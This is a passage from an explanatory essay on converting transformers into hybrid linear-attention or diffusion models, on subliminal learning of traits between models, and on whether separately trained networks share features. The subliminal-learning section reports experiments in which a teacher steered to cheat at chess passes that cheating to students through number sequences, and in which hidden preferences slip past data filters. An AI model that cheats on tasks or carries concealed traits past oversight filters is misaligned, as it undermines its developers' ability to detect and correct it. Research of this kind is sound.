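which is zero only when the two models agree. Suppose the original gives "Dursley" a probability of 80% and "Potter" 20%, while the hybrid gives them 60% and 40%. Then D is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The original's probabilities contain more information than the one word that happens to come next in the text, which helps to explain why conversion needs so few tokens.

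Grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, does little harm when each head can search the whole list of earlier tokens. In linear attention, however, heads that share keys and values also store nearly the same information in their running matrices. HALO therefore gives each head its own copy of the key and value matrices. These copies and an added output gate make the converted model about 10% larger than the original.

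By the 6ND rule, converting a model using 10 billion tokens takes 1/3,000 of the compute needed to pretrain a model of the same size on 30 trillion. The original model also has to process every token to provide predictions for comparison, which adds about 2ND operations and raises the share to 1/2,250. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3 models using only 2.3 billion tokens, less than 1/15,000 of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba had pretrained them.

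### Choosing which layers to keep

*Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) explains why some attention layers are easier to replace than others. For a text of T tokens, the weights of an attention head form a table with T rows and T columns. The entry in row i and column j is the share of token j's value that token i receives. If we split the text after token k, the rows after k and the columns up to k form a block containing the weights that later tokens place on earlier ones. In a linear layer, everything later tokens receive from earlier ones has to pass through a fixed-size memory. A memory with n slots can reproduce the table exactly only if every such block has rank at most n, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows.

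If every later token takes the same average of the earlier tokens, all the rows in the block are equal and one slot is enough. But if a text repeats a passage of 1,000 tokens and a head copies it token by token, each row points to a different earlier token, so the block has rank 1,000 and needs 1,000 slots. An induction head that repeats long passages is therefore much harder to replace than a head that averages over its surroundings.

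This theorem covers one text at a time, but a real layer has to use the same weights for all texts. An update rule that reproduces the table for one text may fail for another. The theorem makes conversion plausible but does not guarantee that training will find weights that work.

The ranks are impractical to compute, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead restricted one layer at a time to a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, which also limits the rank to 2,048, and measured how much the model's long-text scores fell. The most important layers were in the middle of Qwen3-8B and somewhat later in Qwen3-32B, while the early layers hardly mattered. They then replaced half the attention layers of Qwen3-8B. Hybrids that kept attention in the most important layers reached 82% of the transformer's score at 128,000 tokens, compared with 52% for hybrids with evenly spaced attention layers.

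Testing one layer at a time can mislead if two layers do the same job, because removing either does no harm but removing both does. Testing every combination is out of the question, since even a model with 28 layers that keeps seven of them allows 1,184,040 choices. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, instead adjust all the layers together. Their method, FlashMorph, gives each layer an adjustable number α between 0 and 1 and computes

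output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × linear attention.

Training changes only these numbers and penalises high values of α. It uses texts in which the model has to find hidden passwords. The layers with the highest values then keep full attention. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this took about 2 GPU hours, compared with 15 for HALO's method and about 2,600 for the method used to create Jet-Nemotron, an earlier converted model.

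FlashMorph's mixture differs from the finished hybrid, in which each layer has only one kind of attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a new version, FlashMorph2, which samples complete hybrids with the right number of attention layers and trains the weights during the search. FlashMorph2 raised the average score on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, from 63.3 to 65.7 across six combinations of model size and linear layer.

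### From MOHAWK to Jet-Nemotron

Conversion methods developed quickly in 2024. MOHAWK, which produced Phi-Mamba, trained new layers to match the old model's attention tables, then each layer's output, and finally the model's predictions. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) copied attention matrices into Mamba layers, kept some of the attention layers, and used 20 billion tokens. LoLCATs needed only about 40 million tokens because it trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. Its developers applied it to Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters. But the converted 8-billion-parameter model could retrieve almost nothing from texts of 4,000 tokens, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues.

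Nvidia researchers used far more training for *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They started from Qwen2.5 models, kept the feed-forward weights fixed while they searched for the best attention layers, and trained on 400 billion tokens in total. The smaller model keeps two full-attention layers. Gu and colleagues reported that it generates up to 53.6 times as many tokens per second as comparable transformers on long texts, largely because its small cache leaves enough memory to process many more requests at once.

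Chen and colleagues tested the same model on "needle in a haystack" tasks, which hide an item in a long text and ask for it. The model found the item in 84% to 99.8% of cases at 32,000 tokens, depending on the task, but never at 128,000. This abrupt failure probably comes more from position encoding than from the linear layers' capacity. Attention with the usual position encoding works poorly on texts much longer than those in training, so in their own converted model, Chen and colleagues removed the encoding from the remaining attention layers and added it to the linear ones. Leaving it in the attention layers reduced recall at 128,000 tokens from 79.9% to 19.7%.

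HypeNet-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model converted from Qwen3-1.7B, found the hidden item more often than the original at 128,000 tokens. It was less reliable at 32,000 tokens, where the original found the item every time. Conversion can therefore improve recall in very long texts while worsening it at lengths the original already handled well.

### Larger models and fairer comparisons

Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters into hybrids. Their procedure ends with ordinary next-token training on instructions or worked solutions, rather than training to match the original model's predictions. To isolate the effect of the architecture, they gave the original transformers the same final training. On eight reasoning benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter hybrid averaged 63.0, while the transformer averaged 64.1 with the final training and 59.2 without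 it. The hybrid's lead over the published Qwen3-32B therefore came from the training data, not the new layers.

Its new layers use Gated KalmaNet, a relative of Gated DeltaNet that takes all earlier keys into account when it corrects an entry. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Gated KalmaNet averaged 56.8 on the reasoning tests, compared with 55.1 for Gated DeltaNet. Hybrids with sliding windows instead of fixed-size memories did at least 5.5% worse on long texts, even though the windows used more memory.

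Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues had found the opposite, but only for models without full-attention layers and mostly for conversions that used less compute. The result is easier to reconcile with Qiao and colleagues' finding that their hybrids differed mainly early in training. A conversion is so short that differences between layer types may not have time to disappear.

### Training on the hybrid's own writing

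A hybrid can match the original on existing text and still fail when it writes a long answer. During conversion it usually reads text from a fixed collection, but in use it reads its own earlier tokens, so a mistake enters the running matrix and affects everything that follows. If a model had a 0.1% chance per token of making an unrecoverable error, about 37% of its answers would reach 1,000 tokens without one, but fewer than one in 20,000 would reach 10,000.

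*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the hybrid on its own answers. In this method, OPAL, the hybrid writes a continuation and the original model gives its probabilities for every token, including those after a mistake. Training then brings the hybrid's probabilities closer to the original's. The continuations start at 512 tokens, and their length doubles whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000.

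They tested this idea by training the same hybrid of Qwen3-4B separately on 400 million tokens from each of three sources. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the hybrid solved 33.3% after training on its own answers, 17.5% after training on the original model's answers and 17.1% after training on existing text. After training on 2 billion tokens of its own writing, it solved 52.5%, while the original solved 73.8%. On MATH-500, an easier set, the scores were closer, with 92.0% for the hybrid and 96.4% for the original.

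The table summarises the main conversions, with the comparison transformer's scores in brackets. The recall ranges cover three tasks of differing difficulty.

| Converted model | Original | Training tokens | Faster generation | Long-text results | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 400 billion | Up to 53.6 times | Recall 84–99.8% at 32,000 tokens, 0% at 128,000 | Not compared here |
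| HypeNet-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.3 billion | Up to 3 times | Recall 45–99.8% at 128,000 tokens (15–96%) | Everyday reasoning 55.9 (58.5) |
| Priming, 8B | Qwen3-8B | Under 150 billion | 1.8–2.3 times | About 3.5% below the transformer | Reasoning 56.8 (57.4) |
| Priming, 32B | Qwen3-32B | Under 0.5% of pretraining | 1.3–2.1 times | About 5% below the transformer | Reasoning 63.0 (64.1) |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B | 3 billion | About 2 times | Recall 100% up to 32,000 tokens (99.9%) | Mathematics 67.6 (81.1) |
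| OPAL-MiMo | MiMo-7B | 3 billion | About 2 times | Recall 97.7% up to 32,000 tokens (97.0%) | Mathematics 72.2 (77.3) |

The speeds are not comparable across rows because the teams used different text lengths, batch sizes and chips. Test conditions also affect the scores. When Raje and colleagues tested the larger HypeNet-5B on a broader set of recall tasks, it averaged 58.0%. Its mathematics score was 6.4, compared with 58.5 for the model it was converted from.

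Some of that collapse probably comes from the training text, because a converted model seems to best retain the abilities that its conversion data exercise. Chen and colleagues used only educational web pages and acknowledge that conversion may weaken the instruction-following their original model had learned in post-training. Raje and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and artificial retrieval tasks, which they also tested most thoroughly. Their models kept only 87% and 94% of the originals' performance on everyday reasoning and general knowledge.

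### How much full attention has to remain

Lan and colleagues varied the number of full-attention layers when they tested FlashMorph2 on Qwen3-1.7B. The hybrids in the table use Gated DeltaNet in their other layers.

| Linear layers for each full-attention layer | Average score on RULER |
|---|---|
| None (the original) | 87.7 |
| 1 | 80.7 |
| 3 | 74.5 |
| 6 | 64.5 |
| All layers linear | 21.9 |

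The losses varied by task. With three linear layers for each full-attention layer, the hybrid scored 84.8 on finding hidden items, compared with 99.5 for the original. On following a chain of variable assignments, it scored 58.8, compared with 95.7 for the original. It was slightly better than the original at answering questions about documents.

Other teams also found that recall fell sharply when they removed all full attention. QRWKV6-7B, a fully linear model converted from Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.1% on the recall tests that Raje and colleagues ran, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 100%. Conversion has so far worked well only when the new model keeps some of the old one's ability to search a list of earlier tokens.

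### Scale and training from scratch

Priming's 32-billion-parameter hybrid is much smaller than the leading open-weight models. LoLCATs reached 405 billion parameters, but with a cruder method. DeepSeek switched a still larger model to sparse attention when it made V3.2, but this was a milder change because it kept the old attention heads and the full cache.

Chen and colleagues say that converted hybrids typically perform worse than hybrids trained from scratch. A fair test would train the same hybrid from random weights on all the text the original model had seen. That would take thousands of times as much compute as a small conversion run, so most of the available comparisons are indirect. Small models trained from scratch with HypeNet's position encoding reached 93.5% recall on texts 64 times as long as those in training, which Chen and colleagues report was better than they achieved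 by conversion.

Conversion is most useful for making an existing model cheaper to serve, or for testing a new design before paying for a full training run. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of layer in models with the same starting weights and training data. Such a test may favour layers that resemble attention closely enough to use its old matrices.

### Converting language models to diffusion

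Developers can also turn an autoregressive model into a diffusion model by keeping all its layers and changing the training task. In *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (2025), Gong and colleagues converted GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, using fewer than 200 billion tokens. They gradually removed the mask that hides later tokens, which gave attention heads trained only on earlier tokens time to adapt. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the position before it, and they kept this arrangement, so the converted model also predicts each missing token from the preceding position.

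Bie and colleagues made the change gradual in another way when they produced LLaDA2.0-flash. A diffusion model that generates one token per block works much like an autoregressive model. They started with one-token blocks, enlarged them in stages to 4,096 tokens and then reduced them to 32 for practical use. The finished model has 100 billion parameters, about three times as many as Priming's largest hybrid.

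Converting a model to diffusion takes more training, however. Ye and colleagues made *Dream 7B* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to pretrain the original. As in continued pretraining, a high learning rate quickly erased what the original had learned.

### What a converted model inherits

Conversion lets developers reuse weights in a different architecture from the one in which they were trained. They copy the feed-forward parts, which contain most of the weights, into a hybrid unchanged, along with most of the weights in the attention layers they keep. Later training adjusts all of these weights. Raje and colleagues at first trained the old attention layers at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the new linear ones, but trained all layers at the same rate once the hybrid was learning from its own answers.

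The experiments on layer choice suggest that hybrids continue to use the original model's retrieval mechanisms. If a hybrid learned new ones, the choice of which old attention layers to keep should matter less. However, the position of attention layers might also matter in a model trained from scratch. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* provides stronger evidence because it traces retrieval to individual heads that the hybrid took from the original model.

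The mechanisms in the replaced layers are less likely to survive. A linear layer cannot search a list of earlier tokens, so if the original layer contained an induction head, the hybrid has to copy text by a different procedure, or other layers have to do the copying. Training does not determine which of these happens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues got better results from matching only the internal values at the end of the network than from matching every layer's output. Matching only the end gives the earlier layers more freedom to compute the result differently.

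Some hybrids that had learned to match the original model's predictions on ordinary text still behaved differently elsewhere, falling into repetition when they wrote long answers. Even two models that behave alike on every test may use different mechanisms. Researchers could check the kept layers by switching off the heads that perform induction in the original and seeing whether the hybrid loses the same ability. The replaced layers have no such heads, so researchers would have to trace how information moves through the running matrix, as Wang and colleagues did for Mamba.

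## What do models share when no weights are copied?

A model trained from random weights can still resemble earlier models. An earlier model may have written some of its training text, selected the documents it learns from, or graded its answers. The new model may also develop the same mechanisms independently because it has to solve the same task. However, the earlier model's outputs can pass on peculiarities that independent training would be unlikely to reproduce.

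### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. In 2025 DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples with the help of R1, mostly worked solutions, and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on them. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

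R1's written solutions show each step, so a model could learn to solve problems from them even if it shares none of R1's weights and has a different architecture. But that model only has to produce similar text, so it may compute the text by a different procedure.

Developers also train on model-written text without planning to. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts. From these, they estimated that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Any new model trained on recent publications therefore learns partly from older models' style.

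A model can even influence another without writing anything. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) to favour something, such as owls, and calculate a score for each pair of answers:

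w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer, p is the prompt, s is the system prompt, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. If the two answers are equally probable without the system prompt, and the system prompt makes the preferred one 1.5 times as probable as the other, w is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A student trained only on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the teacher's preference, even though the teacher wrote none of the answers. Developers who use one model to filter data or grade answers for another may unintentionally pass on preferences in a similar way.

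### The subliminal learning experiments

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a system prompt told the teacher model that it loved owls. A typical prompt then gave it five numbers and asked for up to ten more, each with at most three digits. Software discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format.

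The student started from the same base model as the teacher. The researchers fine-tuned it on the prompts and the filtered answers, without the system prompt, and then asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways. GPT-4.1 nano chose owls 12% of the time before training and over 60% afterwards. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt, showed no comparable increase. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps instead of numbers.

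Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden meaning in the numbers and found none. Other language models could not identify the trait by reading the data. Shuffling the numbers across answers preserved their overall frequencies but sharply reduced the effect.

The preference passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but not from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o started from the same initial weights, and they offer this as the explanation. In a simpler experiment, small image classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on meaningless images, but only if they shared the teacher's initial weights.

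### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for this condition. Suppose that training a teacher on some trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. On an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, its outputs then change by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight. The student still has the original weights. If it takes one step of gradient descent, with step size η, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

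Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.

The dot product of the two changes shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher's update Δ_T was a gradient descent step on the trait, the student's step usually strengthens the trait too, even though the student's training data contain no mention of it.

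A model with two weights illustrates this. The first weight determines how strongly it prefers owls. On a certain list of numbers, one of the model's outputs rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight by 1, which also raises the output by 0.5. The student trains only on this output. With a step size of 1, its weights change by 0.5 × (0.5, 1) = (0.25, 0.5), and the increase in the first weight makes it prefer owls slightly more.

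In an unrelated student model, raising the owl weight might lower the output by 0.5. Training that student to produce the same rise in output would change its weights by 0.5 × (−0.5, 1) = (−0.25, 0.5), which would reduce its preference for owls. The links between owls and numbers arise by chance from each model's weights, so the same data affects a student with different links differently.

The argument covers one small step and leaves open how strong the effect is. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a system prompt doesn't change them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the system-prompt case. It found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal values. Fine-tuning on numbers the teacher had generated gave the student a vector that pointed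 in nearly the same direction, and reversing the student's shift along that vector removed over half of the acquired preference.

The same vector affects what a model says about animals and which numbers it writes, but its effect on the numbers differs between models. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model had written under the influence of that trait.

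Another experiment suggests that the links don't depend on meaning. A model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If so, random noise in the weights should weaken that learned association. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same noise to the teacher and the student, but subliminal learning became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

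### Replications and disputes

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust subliminal learning is. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change the matrix in. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

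Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect at low ranks to unsuitable learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to produce the effect. The researchers suggest that a restricted student can't fit the numbers in complicated ways, so it adopts the teacher's preference, which is a simpler solution.

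The effect also depends on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' best cases, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with a starting level of 8.9%. Testing can easily miss a trait that appears only with the right prompt.

Tests may also miss a transferred trait because they check for a different one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured transfer between 30 favourite colours and found that students often acquire a preference related to the teacher's rather than the same one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained a chain of models, each on the outputs of the one before. If a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the chain.

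More complex traits can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's. In another experiment, a steering vector made the teacher cheat in a chess environment. Students trained on its numbers cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

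In another experiment, a teacher model learned to count letters in a text. Students trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% when corrections were restricted to the attention layers, and reached 44.1% with corrections in all layers. The students in two of the experiments, as well as the French-speaking students, trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text alone.

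### Can hidden traits cross to a different model?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) directly tested whether subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. They trained small Pythia and OLMo models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, using many different training settings. A run counted as successful if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows the share of successful runs and the median gain in those runs.

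| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
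| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it was usually weak between different models. In many of the strongest Pythia cases, the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had suffered. Pythia and OLMo are also both transformers with similar tokenizers, so the last row provides little evidence about a very different architecture.

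Dubiński and colleagues also tested a less similar pair of models. They trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, whose design includes Mamba layers, on text from a Qwen3.6 teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.5% at counting letters and its control scored 9.3%, even though direct training raised the same model's score to 80.9%. The teacher and student differed in weights, training text and architecture, so the test doesn't show which difference prevented the transfer.

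Students pick up traits more easily when they learn from the teacher's probabilities. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher gave a probability for every possible next token, much as in OPAL's conversions. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the student picked up the teacher's preference for bears. But when the researchers used only the teacher's most probable tokens and also removed the names of animals, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model picked up almost nothing from a 160-million-parameter one. So the student learned this preference mainly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

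Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In an experiment called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also repeated, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to show it. Unrelated models trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference. Later checks found that people and language models could often recognise the preference in those answers, so the filter had missed some answers whose meaning revealed it.

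A model with a new architecture, trained from scratch, can acquire whatever an older model's outputs express, including skills, style, opinions and a grader's preferences. It probably won't acquire traits that depend on accidental links inside the older model. The new model also begins pretraining with no concepts for a hidden signal in those outputs to attach to. In most of Tang and colleagues' comparisons of training stages, a Pythia student taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 in pretraining acquired almost nothing from teachers taken from later steps.

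Converted models are an intermediate case because they keep most of the original's weights. Preferences transferred more strongly between Pythia models that started from the same weights, even when the models were trained on text in a different order. This suggests that a partial match is enough for some transfer.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Separately trained models can represent much the same things while distributing them differently among their neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which extract features spread over many neurons, and found close matches even between Pythia and Mamba, which have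 different architectures.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that fewer representations are suitable for a model as it learns more tasks, and that training tends to favour simple ones.

They tested this by giving images to vision models and matching captions to language models. For each item i, they found the k items whose representations were closest to its own in model A, did the same in model B, and measured the overlap:

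score = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in models A and B. If k is 10 and the sets share two items, the score for that item is 0.2. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01. The overlap is therefore above chance but small, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

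Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the similarity scores used to measure convergence can be higher for wider and deeper networks for purely statistical reasons. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly rearranged items. Measures of overall structure then showed little convergence, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. This evidence supports a version of the hypothesis limited to local similarity.

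### Similar representations, different algorithms

Two networks can represent their inputs the same way and still calculate differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, but used one of two procedures to calculate the answer.

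A 12-hour clock shows the difference. Three o'clock is at 90 degrees and five o'clock at 150. The "clock" procedure adds the angles to get 240 degrees, which is eight o'clock. To do this it has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, as in

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The "pizza" procedure averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of four o'clock, and doubling that angle also gives eight. But three and nine are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Two and eight have the same midpoint but a different sum. A pizza network therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle can have a midpoint with a direction on another.

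Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock procedure, while networks whose attention weights were all equal tended to learn the pizza procedure. Both kinds of network learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but the change in architecture changed the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues (2025) later treated both procedures as versions of one more abstract algorithm, so whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

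Random initial weights can also determine which algorithm a transformer learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two-layer transformers that learned to sort lists. Some needed attention only in the first layer, while others needed it in both. Only the algorithm that needed both layers also worked on lists longer than those in training. Four-layer transformers learned one of four solutions, which needed between one and four of the attention layers, and the initial weights influenced which one. Testing these networks only on lists of familiar length would not have revealed the differences.

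### Transformers and hybrids divide the work in similar ways

Ordinary transformers develop a division of labour like the one engineers build into hybrids. Shi, Yin and Li found it by examining rotary position encoding, which most transformers use (*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, 2026). This method rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, with each pair rotating at its own speed. The researchers removed one speed at a time and measured how much each head's attention weights changed.

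Attention heads that retrieve information from distant text depended mostly on the slowest rotations. These rotations hardly change over the length of a text, so the heads search mainly by content. Other heads depended on faster rotations, and therefore on position. Many heads did some of both, so the division is only a tendency.

Shi and colleagues then trained small models with the two functions in separate parts. One was a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, and its full-attention layers had no position encoding. It averaged 29.0% on retrieval tasks, compared with 25.0% for a transformer of similar size. The two models were about equally good at everyday reasoning.

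Work on hybrids supports the same conclusion. Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained small hybrids for *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* and found that a minority of attention heads without position encoding located relevant tokens, while the other parts concentrated on fewer tokens and reduced noise. Linear attention resembled rotary attention in how narrowly it focused and how often it found the relevant token.

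Retrieval also seems to need only a few heads. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the values of individual heads in a version of Qwen3 with those from a slightly altered text, and found that only a few heads in each layer had much effect on the answer. A converted model that kept full attention only in those heads, one in eight, handled long texts as well as a hybrid that kept it in every fourth layer.

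The similarity is weaker at the level of individual steps. In many hybrids, full attention has no position encoding, so information about which tokens are recent has to come from elsewhere. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that the sliding-window or linear layers provide it by leaving a bias towards recent tokens in the vectors, which full attention then uses. A transformer gets the same information from the rotation of its queries and keys.

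Linear-attention layers also help prepare the search. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), removing the earliest linear-attention layer from several hybrids reduced retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with all the full-attention layers in place. That layer preserves the identity of tokens, which later layers need to form the right query. When researchers moved the layer's memory from one prompt to another, the model looked up a different item.

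This is compatible with Qiao and colleagues' finding that restricting a hybrid's more efficient layers to recent text had little effect on long-range prediction, because a restricted layer, unlike a missing one, can still process nearby tokens. Together, the results suggest that linear layers help form the query from nearby text and full attention uses that query to search distant text. In a transformer, attention heads and feed-forward layers do both jobs.

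Some mechanisms may be available in only one kind of architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that certain linear layers can solve "state tracking" problems that transformers cannot. These problems require a model to keep updating its record of a situation, such as the order of several cups as someone repeatedly swaps them.

Gated DeltaNet's update rule shows how a linear layer could do a simple version of this. If the key k has length 1, the factor I − βkkᵀ multiplies the value stored under that key by 1 − β. When β stays between 0 and 1, the value can only shrink or disappear. If developers allow β to reach 2, the multiplier can reach −1, which reverses the value's sign. If a layer reversed the sign at every "1" in a string of digits, the sign would show whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. A hybrid might therefore learn to keep a running record where a transformer would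 have to work out the answer from the stored tokens.

### Which mechanisms does the task force?

A mechanism is likely to reappear if predicting text well requires it and no alternative scores as highly. Copying and retrieval fit this description best, since transformers, Mamba and hybrids all learned some form of them in the experiments. Predicting text also requires information about which words are close together, so models develop ways to represent position even when developers leave out the usual positional encoding.

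The details vary more because training often rewards several solutions equally. Mamba writes information into its memory one position later than a transformer would, and nobody has found a reason the task would require this. When lists are short, the task of sorting them doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. The links between owls and numbers are even more arbitrary because they don't help with either task.

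In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine symmetry operations, such as rotations and reflections of a shape. All the networks used solutions from the same family, but which solutions they learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed. A researcher who had studied one network would know what kind of solution to look for in the next, but would still have to examine it to find out which ones it had learned.

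## How likely is a change of paradigm, and would AI researchers hasten it?

Separately trained models have each learned to copy and retrieve information when their architectures gave them a workable way to do it. How much the next generation of models has in common with this one therefore depends partly on how different its architecture is. People have been betting on how much architectures will change since at least 2022.

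### The Rush–Frankle wager

In 2022, five years after the transformer was introduced, the researcher Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, that it would still lead the field on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on that date. The terms appear on *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold about the bet's outcome.

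Rush explained his side on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He was interested in S4, a state-space model with a very different architecture from the transformer's. He also wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still find something radically new, and he named Albert Gu, who worked on S4 and later co-wrote *Mamba*. But he already expected to lose. Companies plan very large models years ahead, so they avoid major changes, and he thought chip makers would build for the design that already worked.

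The line of research Rush backed did reach large models, but alongside attention, as in Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which contains Mamba layers. Such hybrids make the wager hard to settle because its wording doesn't define "Transformer-like". A Manifold trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as transformers if the experts do. On the podcast, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model made of transformer blocks would count and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

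Hybrids are harder still. In Kimi K3, for example, Frankle could point to the layers that still search a stored list of earlier tokens, and Rush to the linear-attention layers, which are the majority and use a fixed-size memory, as S4 did. The mathematics doesn't decide between them. In Mamba-2, the memory follows the rule S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, where a_t sets how fast old entries fade. If one writes out all the steps, the output for the query q_t is

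o_t = Σ (a_(i+1) ⋯ a_t)(k_iᵀq_t) v_i,

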